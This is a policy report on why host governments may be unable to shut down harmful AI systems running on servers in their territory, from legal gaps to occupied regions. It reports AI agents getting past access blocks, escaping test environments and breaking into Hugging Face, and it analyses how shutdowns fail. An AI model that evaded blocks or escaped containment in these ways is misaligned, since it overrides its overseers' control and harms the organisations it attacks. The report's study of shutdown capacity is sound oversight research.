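# When a State Cannot Shut Down AI Systems Hosted on Its Territory

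## What a government needs in order to shut down a hosted AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on servers in data centers, and every data center is on some state's territory. If a system begins to do serious harm and the company behind it cannot or will not stop it, that state's government is normally the one with the legal right to order the servers shut down and send people in to enforce the order. But a ministry may lack the necessary legislation, the engineers, or even the data center's address, and in some places the government cannot send anyone because someone else controls the area.

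The host state is the state on whose internationally recognised territory the servers stand. A building in a breakaway region is therefore still in the host state, even if the government has had no officials there for years. A government is unable to stop a hosted system if it wants to but lacks the legal power, staff, equipment or territorial control. It is unwilling if it could stop the system but chooses not to, whether or not it says so. Other states might not be able to tell the two apart for weeks. The difference affects what they may do, because every state has a duty to take feasible measures against harm that it knows is leaving its territory.

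A government may be unable to shut down a hosted AI system for three main reasons. It may control its territory but have weak regulators, with no applicable statute and no staff who can identify the right servers. It may have adequate laws and staff but be unable to reach the data center because an occupying army, an unrecognised administration or an armed group controls the road. Or the state may have collapsed, leaving no working ministry to receive a warning or act on it.

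### The agent incidents of 2026

Harm from AI systems already crosses borders. According to the AI Incident Database, on 18 June 2026 an agent (an AI model that carries out many-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) run by the American company OpenAI got past repeated access blocks on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines. It read non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server, though officials knew of no personal Medicare information that it had reached. The Australian public learned of this only in September, when the government announced it (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*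 (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and texts, shows that there were delays within the Australian government too.

A larger incident hit Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and, from 10 July, used that access to break into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research institute, investigated independently and counted about 700 agents in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Anthropic, another American developer, then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems without authorisation. *AI models are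 escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, notes that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while a vendor had given Claude internet access by mistake.

The developers were still running these systems when the break-ins happened. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No government had to find a building or serve an order. A system that keeps running outside its developer's control would be a different problem. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writing that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

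Loss of control here means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The definition excludes ordinary misuse, such as a case mentioned in *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026), where hackers used an AI system against targets in South Korea and the police had people to look for.

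The sources consulted contain no public case of a host state trying and failing to stop an AI system. Most of the evidence on how such a case would go therefore comes by analogy from naval action against pirates off Somalia, the disconnection of hosting firms that served criminals, international assistance in nuclear emergencies, and programs that train governments in computer security. Pirates and nuclear reactors differ from software in obvious ways, so each comparison needs to be justified.

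### How an AI model runs on rented servers

A trained AI model is a set of files that hold billions of numbers. Running it requires servers with AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved. Someone copies the files onto the servers, loads the numbers into the chips' memory and starts a program that feeds in text and returns the model's output. An agent also needs software that lets the model open web pages, run code or send messages, and continue based on the results. Large systems spread this work over many machines, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it.

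The person who runs an AI model may not own any of the equipment. Commonly, one company owns the building and leases out halls or cages inside it, an arrangement called colocation. A second company fills a hall with servers and rents them out by the hour or month. The customer logs in from elsewhere, possibly another country, and may be using a model built by a developer in yet another country. The building's owner knows the server company's name and power bill, and the server company knows the customer by an account and a means of payment, but quite possibly neither knows what the machines are computing.

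Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Training passes an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its numbers after every batch, which takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold the numbers and answer requests. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, notes that many more sites could run a system than could have trained it, and that these sites are smaller and harder to see. A country with no AI industry of its own can therefore become a host state without anyone in its government deciding that it should.

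The rest of this discussion uses the example of a harmful AI system running on a few hundred rented AI chips in a leased data hall. A local company owns the building, the tenant has its registered office abroad, and the developer of the underlying model has no access to this copy. The system is breaking into hospitals and payment firms in other countries. One of those countries has told the host government, which believes the report and wants the system stopped. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 300 chips would draw 300 to 600 kilowatts. That is roughly the load of a large supermarket, so the electricity company would not find it unusual.

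Colgan and colleagues consider a similar case in the United States, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent compromises a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The scenario is deliberately moderate. The system is dangerous, but it runs on identifiable machines, and the emergency is not severe enough that officials would ignore the law.

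### The steps of a shutdown

To stop the system in the data hall, the host government has to learn of the danger, locate the machines, find someone with the legal power to order a shutdown, reach the operator, cut the network or the power if the operator does not act, and confirm that the system has stopped. It can fail if it misses any one of these steps.

**Learning of the danger.** A host government will usually depend on others to warn it, because the victims are abroad and private companies hold the technical records. To receive these warnings, it needs an incident response team, the national or sectoral body that takes reports of computer security incidents and coordinates the response. Foreign counterparts must know how to contact the team, someone must be on duty, and the staff must be able to judge whether a strange report from an unfamiliar sender is true. If any of these is missing,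 the government may leave a warning unread or dismiss it as spam.

Even good information can arrive late. OpenAI had its own logs and security staff and every reason to look, but its alert came on 19 July, nine days after its agents had begun using Hugging Face credentials and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. One internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise its significance. A host government starts with much less. In a Computer Weekly article on a proposed American "kill switch" law, a critic, Marlin, called detection "the real bottleneck". The data-hall example assumes that the government has already detected the problem.

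To shut down a hosted AI system, a government must be able to locate the machines running it. A report from abroad often contains little more than an IP address, which identifies a network but not the machines' physical location. To find the right building and row of racks, officials need customer records from several private firms and the power to demand them quickly. A register of data centers helps, as do inspectors who have been inside them before.

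Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities have to know where AI chips are in order to inspect them or shut them down. They grade the ways of locating chips by technical readiness. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers all rate high, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. Concentrating chips in a small number of registered sites rates medium. Chips that report their own location rate low because no working prototypes exist. These grades measure only technology, though. Inspections also require inspectors, vehicles and a right of entry, and a government with weak regulators may be short of all three.

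Rich jurisdictions also miss things. A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that powers Microsoft's Copilot assistant had 62 gas generators on its grounds, which the public learned about from drone pictures (Hale, 2026, *New Jersey hits data center powering Microsoft Copilot with $1m fine*). It is unclear when the state's regulator first knew of them. A few hundred chips indoors would be much harder to spot than those generators were outdoors.

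A government needs someone with the legal power to order a shutdown. Most governments have officials who can fine a data center or take it to court, but fewer have one who can order a private company to switch off a customer's machines immediately, before any hearing. The telecoms regulator may have powers over networks, the energy regulator over the grid, and the police over evidence of a crime, and each may reasonably think another is responsible. A state can fail to order a shutdown in time because no statute covers the case, because the statute allows only penalties after the fact, or because the only judge with the authority to order one is unavailable.

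A government can declare an operation illegal without stopping it immediately. New Jersey declared the Vineland generators illegal less than a month after the pictures came out, and the site was fined $1 million. But the state also let the generators run for 45 more days, as Outrider's *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (2026) reports. That delay may have been sensible for air pollution, but in the data-hall case it would allow another 45 days of break-ins at hospitals.

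American legislators have begun to address the question of authority. According to the German broadcaster DW, a bill that Rep. Lieu proposed in 2026 would require AI companies to keep a process for disabling or throttling a rogue system. Marlin objected in Computer Weekly that the bill did not specify who would give the order, how quickly, or what would follow if a false alarm shut down an essential service. Marlin added that no US order could reach copies abroad. Ordering the shutdown of those copies would fall to the governments of the countries hosting them, which may lack the authority to do so.

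A shutdown order works fastest if someone with a password or a key obeys it, so the government needs to be able to reach the operator. In a data hall, the operator could mean the landlord, the server company or the tenant, and the host government may have a telephone number for only one of them. The landlord is the likeliest to cooperate because it is local and will still have to deal with the regulator afterwards, but it may have no right under the lease to enter the hall and may not know which machines run the system. The tenant is abroad and can ignore the call. The state therefore needs to prepare in advance by making it a licence condition that every data center keep a contact on duty day and night, and by having an official call the number occasionally to check that someone answers.

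If no one obeys a shutdown order, the government has to act on the building itself or cut the network or power lines that run into it. Cutting the network means reaching every carrier that serves the site, because one missed line leaves the system connected. Carriers outside the country can also cut off a site without the host state's help. Cutting the electricity is no simpler, because data centers have batteries and generators that can keep them running until the fuel runs out. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the department told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators during a heatwave in July 2026, so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning.

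The remaining option is to send people to the site. Police have to enter the building with an engineer who can find the right machines, or else shut down the entire site, including other tenants' systems, which could hold a bank's or a hospital's records. A government with capable staff can limit how much it shuts down. A government without them has to choose between shutting down far too much and shutting down nothing, and it may well hesitate, for good reasons. Where an armed group controls the district, the government cannot carry out either kind of shutdown.

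The government must be able to confirm that the system has stopped. A lack of network traffic shows that the machines are disconnected, but they may still be running. The government needs someone who can examine the servers, secure the stored copy of the model, check the account records for signs of other rented machines, and prevent the tenant from restarting the system. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and argues that lifting the containment measures before neutralisation returns everyone to the original situation. A state without forensic staff has to take the operator's word that the system has stopped, as do the states that asked for the shutdown, unless the host state lets their experts in.

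### Why even the United States could not count on a fast shutdown

Few governments have more lawyers, engineers and police than the United States, so it is a useful upper bound on what a state can do. In a white paper published on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues asked whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. They order the possible responses in six steps, with grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly.

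| Rung | Response | Who acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the accounts in use |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment that the developer does not control |
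| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials have to reach many private firms, with legal powers that are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses machines outside US jurisdiction |

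In the table, private firms carry out the first four rungs of the ladder. The state enters only at the fourth, with a court order, or at the fifth and sixth, with compulsion. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which the upper rungs can fail and leave the power grid as the only means of shutdown: the developer does not want to act, the developer cannot act, someone or something has compromised the controls, or no one can agree in time that the situation is bad enough. The last could happen in any cabinet, even without malice or a lack of money.

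They find that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power. The machines might be hard to locate. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running when the grid connection failed. It is also unclear which body could order what, and under which statute. If the firms will not act voluntarily, officials would in practice have to go to court, and cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". They add that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

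The paper reasons from law and a hypothetical case, and nobody has tested its argument in practice. It leaves out international coordination and covers only systems that could not quickly set themselves up again elsewhere. In a true national emergency, officials might act first and resolve the legal questions later, which Colgan and colleagues allow for by choosing a moderate case. Still, the argument seems hard to refute for the kind of incident that would come first, one that is serious but not obviously catastrophic.

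Inability is thus a matter of degree. American officials would probably get a court order, but only after a delay. A government with no statute but a cooperative landlord might get the same result sooner with a simple request. Another government might have all the necessary legal powers but no staff to enforce them. The shutdown has to come before the harm does, so calling a state "able" or "unable" is of little use without specifying how long the shutdown would take.

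### Which responses presuppose other states

Some incidents would require several governments to act, even if each were competent. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption is justified in responding to them. Class 0 calls for closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, or at most disrupting a single data center, without serious restrictions on infrastructure. Class 1 justifies shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions and parts of the network. If the AI system is actively working against human control, the Class 1 response also includes international coordination. Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power, with damage that could affect billions of people. For accidents, as opposed to adversarial systems, simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions fall under Class 2.

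The data hall is a minor incident under Gruetzemacher's scheme because it is one site and needs only Class 0 measures. Class 0 covers events that a developer can easily stop without outside help. But the developer in the example has no access, and the host government may be unable to get into the building. Incidents are ranked by the severity of the response, on the assumption that someone can carry it out. Without that assumption, even a Class 0 incident can need foreign engineers, network carriers or police. Gruetzemacher sets the geopolitics aside, noting only that the global spread of an entrenched system will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty.

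## Regulators and incident responders in countries with fast-growing data-center sectors

The data hall in the example could be in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) reports figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield showing that Johor's working capacity grew from 94 megawatts in 2023 to 1,110 megawatts in the first half of 2026. Another 602 megawatts were under construction and 2,486 were planned. The 300 chips in the example would use less than a thousandth of the 2026 working capacity.

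Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also want data centers. The UAE is much richer than the others, so it gives some idea of how much wealth helps. Malaysia has the fullest public record of the four.

### Malaysia

The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office expects Malaysia's data-center capacity to grow from about 0.86–1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to 3–4 gigawatts by 2029 (*Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, 2026). The property firm JLL expects faster growth, to 2.055 gigawatts by the end of 2026 (Ong, *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*, 2026). Malaysia's energy ministry expects data centers to use 11% of the country's electricity in 2027 and 21% by 2050 (The Straits Times, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, 2026).

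Malaysia's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, which took effect on 26 August 2024, contains the nearest thing to a shutdown power. The National Cyber Security Agency administers the act. Under section 35, once an investigator confirms an incident involving critical infrastructure, the agency's chief executive may direct the infrastructure's owner or operator to take the measures needed to respond. A firm that ignores the directive faces a fine of up to 200,000 ringgit (about $48,000), up to three years' imprisonment for those responsible, or both.

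Parliament wrote the Act to protect Malaysian systems from attack, but in the example the attack comes from a Malaysian site. A section 35 directive can go only to a firm that officials have designated as running critical infrastructure. The law firm LHAG (2024) lists energy and "information, communication and digital" among the covered sectors, so officials could designate a large data center. They are unlikely to have designated a tenant that moved in last month. The hospitals under attack are abroad, so they are not Malaysian critical infrastructure either.

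Other sections of the Act would help with parts of the job. The chief executive may demand information from anyone, which could help officials find the right racks. Officers with a magistrate's warrant may force their way into a building and seal equipment too large to remove. They need no warrant if waiting would endanger the evidence. But these search powers apply only to suspected offences under the Act itself. Hacking falls instead under the Computer Crimes Act 1997, which a new bill is meant to replace, as Sallehuddin and Rahim (2026) reported in *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better*.

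A recent dispute over AI chips shows the practical limits of the Malaysian government's authority over data centers. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, brings its own servers and chips into rented data centers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). It was accused of channeling restricted American chips to Chinese users. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*). He was considering a new law to let the government monitor data centers.

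The United States then put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. On 24 November, Malaysia announced that its investment authority would advise every data-center operator not to host the listed firms or lease space to them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). By 3 December, one operator, DayOne, had cut ties with Speedmatrix (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*). DayOne acted three weeks after the minister's remark, and it did so because of a foreign government's list. Officials had less reason to hurry than they would in the example, because no one was breaking into hospitals. Still, a minister who cannot find a law for investigating a tenant would probably struggle to find one for shutting down the tenant's systems.

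The episode also showed that the investment authority has some record of data-center operators and tenants, since it could state that a related Indonesian company was neither in Malaysia. It is unclear how complete this record is. The government counts 117 approved projects, 55 of them operating, while the law firm Pinsent Masons counts 187 operating and planned data centers. Johari wants applicants to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips, which suggests that officials do not always have this information now. A government task force already vets proposals and had received more than 40 in 2026 by mid-September, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026).

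Malaysia is also drafting an AI Governance Bill, which it expects to put before parliament in early 2027 (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)). The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in October that the government knew of the risk that AI systems could avoid being switched off (Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). The bill would set up incident reporting, and the government is working on crisis protocols. But when Gobind described the protocols, the risks he mentioned were those of chatbots and children's emotional dependence on them (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)). Protocols designed for those risks would not necessarily help responders get into a data center at night.

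### Indonesia and the attack of June 2024

Indonesia is building more slowly. Cushman & Wakefield counted 2,382 megawatts under construction in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2026, including 1,898 in Malaysia and Thailand. That leaves at most 484 megawatts for Indonesia. AMRO describes Indonesia's data-center rules as more fragmented than Malaysia's, with no single office that approves investments.

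Indonesia's communications ministry requires online services to register and can block those that do not. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the gaming platform Steam for missing the registration deadline. Blocking cuts Indonesian users off from a service, so it would not stop the system in the data hall, which has no Indonesian users. The ministry would also need to know which building the machines are in, and the register lists services, not their locations.

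The government faced a much easier case in June 2024, at its own temporary national data center in Surabaya. The center held systems for ministries and local governments. Telkom, the state-controlled telecoms company, ran it under contract, so officials knew the address and could call the operator.

According to the national cyber agency, BSSN, someone began trying to disable the security software on the center's servers late on 17 June. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 20 June, the attackers installed malicious files, deleted parts of the file system and shut down services. They used ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Immigration systems failed at airports, causing long queues. On 24 June officials disclosed the cause and a ransom demand of $8 million, which the government refused to pay.

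The attack affected more than 230 public agencies. The head of BSSN, Hinsa Siburian, told parliament that 98% of the data at the center had no backup. The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said that backup was available but optional, and that agencies often went without it because of their budgets. President Joko Widodo ordered an audit.

The immigration service was working again within days, after moving its systems to Amazon's cloud. Other agencies waited longer. On 3 July the attackers apologised and released the key for free. On 12 July, 22 days after the attack, the government reported that it had recovered data for 30 services at 12 ministries.

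In the Surabaya attack, more than two days passed between the first tampering and the encryption, and nobody prevented the encryption even though the state had full legal authority to inspect the site. Officials would have less access to a privately owned data center and less reason to monitor it. The attack does not show that Indonesia was unable to cut the power in Surabaya, since stopping a data center is easier than restoring one.

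### Kenya and the United Arab Emirates

Kenya has perhaps a few tens of megawatts of data-center capacity in operation. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced a geothermal-powered data center there that was to start at 100 megawatts and could grow to a gigawatt. Peak demand on Kenya's grid was about 2.3 gigawatts in 2025.

Kenya's main statute is the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act 2018, under which police can get court orders to search for and seize computer data. A 2025 amendment lets a national committee order websites and applications to be made inaccessible. No case has come to light of officials using the Act to stop a data center, but they have seized equipment from a foreign technology company. In May 2023 the data protection commissioner told Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their eyes, to stop collecting data.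 Worldcoin carried on for about two months, until the interior ministry suspended it in early August. Within days, police raided its Nairobi warehouse and took away machines.

The UAE has more money and a shorter chain of command. The state or its investment funds hold large stakes in both national telecoms carriers, and the chairman of G42 is the country's national security adviser. He could presumably have a system shut down within hours, with or without statutory authority. Abu Dhabi is building a five-gigawatt AI campus, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. But influence over that campus may not help officials find a small tenant running 300 chips in a rented hall elsewhere.

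| | Malaysia | Indonesia | Kenya | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity now | 0.86–1 GW at end of 2025 (AMRO); 1.1 GW in Johor alone by mid-2026 (Yaacob) | A few hundred MW | Perhaps a few tens of MW | Several hundred MW |
| Planned | 3–4 GW by 2029 (AMRO) | At most 484 MW under construction in mid-2026 | 100 MW site announced in 2024, with room for 1 GW | 5 GW campus |
| Who may order a stop | NACSA's chief executive, under the Cyber Security Act 2024, for designated firms only; no case of use found | Communications ministry, under the electronic information law; used to block services, no case found against a data center | Courts and police, under the 2018 cybercrime Act; no case found against a data center | Courts and prosecutors, under the 2021 cybercrime law; no case found against a data center |
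| Register | Investment authority's records of operators and tenants; separate register of critical firms | Online services, not buildings | Firms that handle personal data; none of facilities found | None of facilities found |
| Incident response team | NACSA's command center; designated firms must report incidents at once | BSSN; handled the 2024 attack | National team at the communications regulator; logged 2.5 billion threat events in early 2025 | National team, overseen by a Cyber Security Council |
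| Who can cut the power | Tenaga Nasional, in Peninsular Malaysia | PLN | Kenya Power | State utilities of each emirate |

Comparable staff numbers are not available for the four incident response teams, and the existing figures measure other things. Kenya's 2.5 billion threat events, for example, are mostly automated probes counted by machine, and the total cannot be used to estimate how many people would be on duty to read a strange email from a foreign hospital. In Malaysia, designated firms must report an incident immediately, give details within six hours and supplement them within 14 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Cyber Security Incident Notification Regulations*. These deadlines apply to the victims of an attack, so the landlord of the data hall, who has not been attacked, may have nothing to report.

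State-owned or state-linked utilities supply the power in all four countries, so a government would know which company to contact. It is much less clear whether the government may lawfully tell a utility to disconnect a customer because of what the customer's computers are doing, since electricity laws mostly deal with unpaid bills, theft, safety and shortages.

### When the operator is a foreign company

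A regulator in Johor or Nairobi can visit a data center, but the person with administrative access to its systems may work in Seattle. AMRO estimates that an average data center creates only 30 to 50 permanent jobs once it is running, and notes that sites in Johor sometimes call in staff from Singapore for urgent support. Local employees may be able to maintain the cooling and replace a broken disk but lack the authority to close a customer's account. They would pass a shutdown order to headquarters, where lawyers would ask whether it was valid and whether obeying it would breach the customer's contract or the law in the company's home country.

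In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues estimated how common this arrangement is. They searched for data-center projects in 193 countries and built an open registry of 775 non-U.S. projects in 123 countries, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded who operated each project and used the reported investment as a rough measure of its computing capacity.

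American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American-operated share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, and those operated by companies from the host country made up 11%. Kenya was one of only five countries with both American and Chinese operators.

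Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the registry's projects, or 36% by value. Many projects were still only planned, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and the data are now two years old. The registry draws on news articles and announcements, which rarely cover a few hundred chips in someone else's building. It is good evidence that foreign firms run most of the large sites with known operators, but it provides little evidence about small sites.

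Richardson and colleagues see data-center operators as a way for the operators' home governments to regulate AI abroad. International law recognises a state's jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they work, so the US government could in principle order an American cloud company to stop a machine in Nairobi. The United States hosts 54% of world capacity, and they estimate that its jurisdiction could extend to about 76% if American-operated sites abroad are included. They note that actual control also depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. For the host government, this means that the operator's home government may be able to stop the system, or may give the operator conflicting instructions.

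The same arrangement looks risky from the American side. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and could gain leverage over the United States if too much of its AI industry depended on foreign sites. The power to order a shutdown is one such power, so companies and their home governments may resist a broad shutdown law even if they would welcome its use against a rogue system. Brookings also points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-center facilities in the Middle East.

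A large foreign cloud company could often stop a system faster than any regulator, so a foreign operator is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Such a company has engineers on duty around the clock and can suspend an account from anywhere, without a warrant, if its terms of service allow it. The Indonesian immigration service recovered by moving to one such company's cloud while the government was still working on its own data center. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI itself stopped the test runs. If a government has only a few engineers and no relevant statute, a good contact at Amazon or Microsoft may help more than a new law.

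This works if the harmful system runs on the cloud company's own machines and the company agrees that it is harmful. Speedmatrix owned its servers and rented only the space. A landlord in that position has no account to suspend, but it can lock the door or turn off the power if the lease allows. The data-hall example falls in between, because the tenant rents the chips from a server company. If that company is small, foreign and hard to reach, the government faces the drawbacks of a foreign operator without the benefit of round-the-clock staff.

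American policy could also change which companies run data centers in these countries. In November 2026 President Trump announced a move to restrict American companies from building data centers abroad, though the details are unsettled. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity could be affected, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). If smaller companies built the data centers instead, host governments would have fewer operators able to act quickly on their behalf.

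### Why a high cybersecurity score is weak evidence

Governments often cite the Global Cybersecurity Index as proof that they are prepared. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, released the fifth edition in September 2024. A country can earn up to 20 points in each of five areas: laws, technical institutions, national organisation, capacity development (which includes training) and cooperation. Governments fill in a questionnaire and attach documents, which ITU reviewers check.

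Malaysia, Indonesia, Kenya and the UAE all scored at least 95 out of 100, which put them in the top tier with 42 other countries. Indonesia received its result less than three months after the Surabaya attack. The high score is consistent with the attack because the index measures commitments. Indonesia had a cyber agency, a strategy and an incident response team, but it had no backup for 98% of the data in the attacked data center, a gap that an assessment of national institutions was unlikely to reveal.

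A low ITU cybersecurity score is probably more informative than a high one, since it may mean that a country has no incident response team. The ITU gives a country credit for having a team but does not check whether the team could get a data hall shut down at night. A timed drill would be a better test. Under section 24 of Malaysia's Cyber Security Act, the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Agency can already run exercises with designated firms, but has to give them written notice first.

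## Servers in occupied, unrecognised and ungoverned territory

Malaysian officials could physically reach the data hall. Suppose instead that the hall is in a district the host government lost control of ten years ago. The government can still sign a shutdown order, and most other states still regard it as the only body that can let foreign engineers into the country. But someone else has the keys to the building, runs the electricity substation and decides which cables carry the traffic.

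A foreign army may occupy the district where a server hall stands. Other districts may be run by a de facto authority, which governs in practice but which other states do not recognise as the government. Some districts have no settled authority at all, as in parts of Myanmar's borderlands, where armed groups protect scam compounds. An outside state that wants the hall shut down has to find out who can lawfully give permission and who can actually turn the system off.

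### Crimea's move to Russian networks

*The Internet in Crimea* (Fontugne, Ermoshina and Aben, 2020) traces what happened to the peninsula's internet connections after Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in early 2014. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and public collectors record these announcements, so researchers can reconstruct the chain of networks that leads to a given place. Fontugne and colleagues did this for 111 networks that operated in Crimea between 2012 and 2019, and calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a given carrier was to lie on the path to each one. They also held 45 interviews with internet providers, journalists, Ukrainian officials and others.

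Until 2014, Crimean traffic ran mostly through Ukrainian carriers. In April 2014 the Russian state telecoms company, Rostelecom, announced that it had finished a submarine cable to the peninsula, and on 24 July its local agent, Miranda Media, first appeared as a carrier for Crimean networks. That year, 55 of the 78 active networks depended strongly on Miranda Media (a dependence score above 0.5) in at least one monthly check. The other 23 kept most of their paths through Ukraine. By October some networks had returned to Ukrainian carriers because Miranda Media cost more and performed worse.

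Crimea's three main providers still had Ukrainian connections in early 2017. This became public that May, when Ukraine's president banned several popular Russian websites and users in Crimea saw Ukrainian block pages. Ukraine reportedly stopped carrying Crimean traffic on 12 July. A week later, the two biggest providers moved all their paths to Miranda Media within hours of each other.

Ukraine thus kept some control over Crimean traffic for more than three years after it lost the peninsula, but that control was weak because a provider with a Russian connection could switch to it. By the end of 2017 all the paths ran through two Russian carriers, Rostelecom and Fiord, so Russia could isolate a Crimean data hall and Ukraine could not. Ukrainian police had lost the ability to enter buildings there in 2014, though routing data cannot show who had physical access.

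The change was much faster in Kherson, which Russian forces captured in March 2022. Cloudflare's *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* (2022) describes a network there whose traffic was passing through Russian networks by early May, with one recorded path running through Miranda Media. The rerouting lasted only a few days, but it suggests that an occupier with a cable and a carrier already nearby can redirect a network's traffic in weeks rather than years.

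Crimea's electricity supply also shifted from Ukraine to Russia. The peninsula still drew most of its power from mainland Ukraine in November 2015, when saboteurs blew up the pylons and left well over a million people without power. Within six months, Russia had its own power lines to Crimea running. Until then, Ukraine could have cut the power to a Crimean data hall only by cutting it to nearly everyone else.

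### Transnistria and Yemen

Transnistria, a strip of Moldova east of the river Dniester, broke away as the Soviet Union collapsed and has governed itself since, with Russian support. Its main internet provider is Interdnestrcom, according to RIPE NCC's *Country Report 2022* (2022). Interdnestrcom reports 344,383 mobile users and 127,496 high-speed internet customers. Sheriff, a local conglomerate, owns the company.

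Moldova's government has tried to bring Interdnestrcom inside the law. *Moldova plans to extend operating licence to telco in separatist Transnistria* (Ernst, 2019) reports that the government planned to license the company for mobile frequencies that two licensed competitors, Orange Moldova and Moldcell, did not want it to have. The idea came from the officials who handle the conflict with Transnistria. A licence would give the Moldovan regulator a formal relationship with the company and a contact there, but little power over it, because Interdnestrcom could keep operating if Moldova withdrew the licence.

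An IP address may not reveal that a server is in occupied, unrecognised or ungoverned territory. Bird.bg's *Head of ‘Pirate’ Telecom from Transnistria Opened Bulgarian Internet Services Company* found that Sergei Ganja, a top manager of a Sheriff telecoms firm, had owned a Bulgarian company that supplied IP addresses in Europe and Moldova. In 2017 a holiday resort belonging to the Moldovan government was using one of those addresses. An investigator who looked up the registration could have lost days by going to Bulgaria first.

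In Yemen, two authorities claim the same national network. When the Houthis, an armed movement from the north, took the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014, they gained control of the telecoms ministry and YemenNet, the state-owned provider that had served the whole country since 2001. Citizen Lab's *Information Controls during Military Operations* (2015) found that filtering then changed substantially, with blocks on a wide range of political content and on every address under Israel's national domain.

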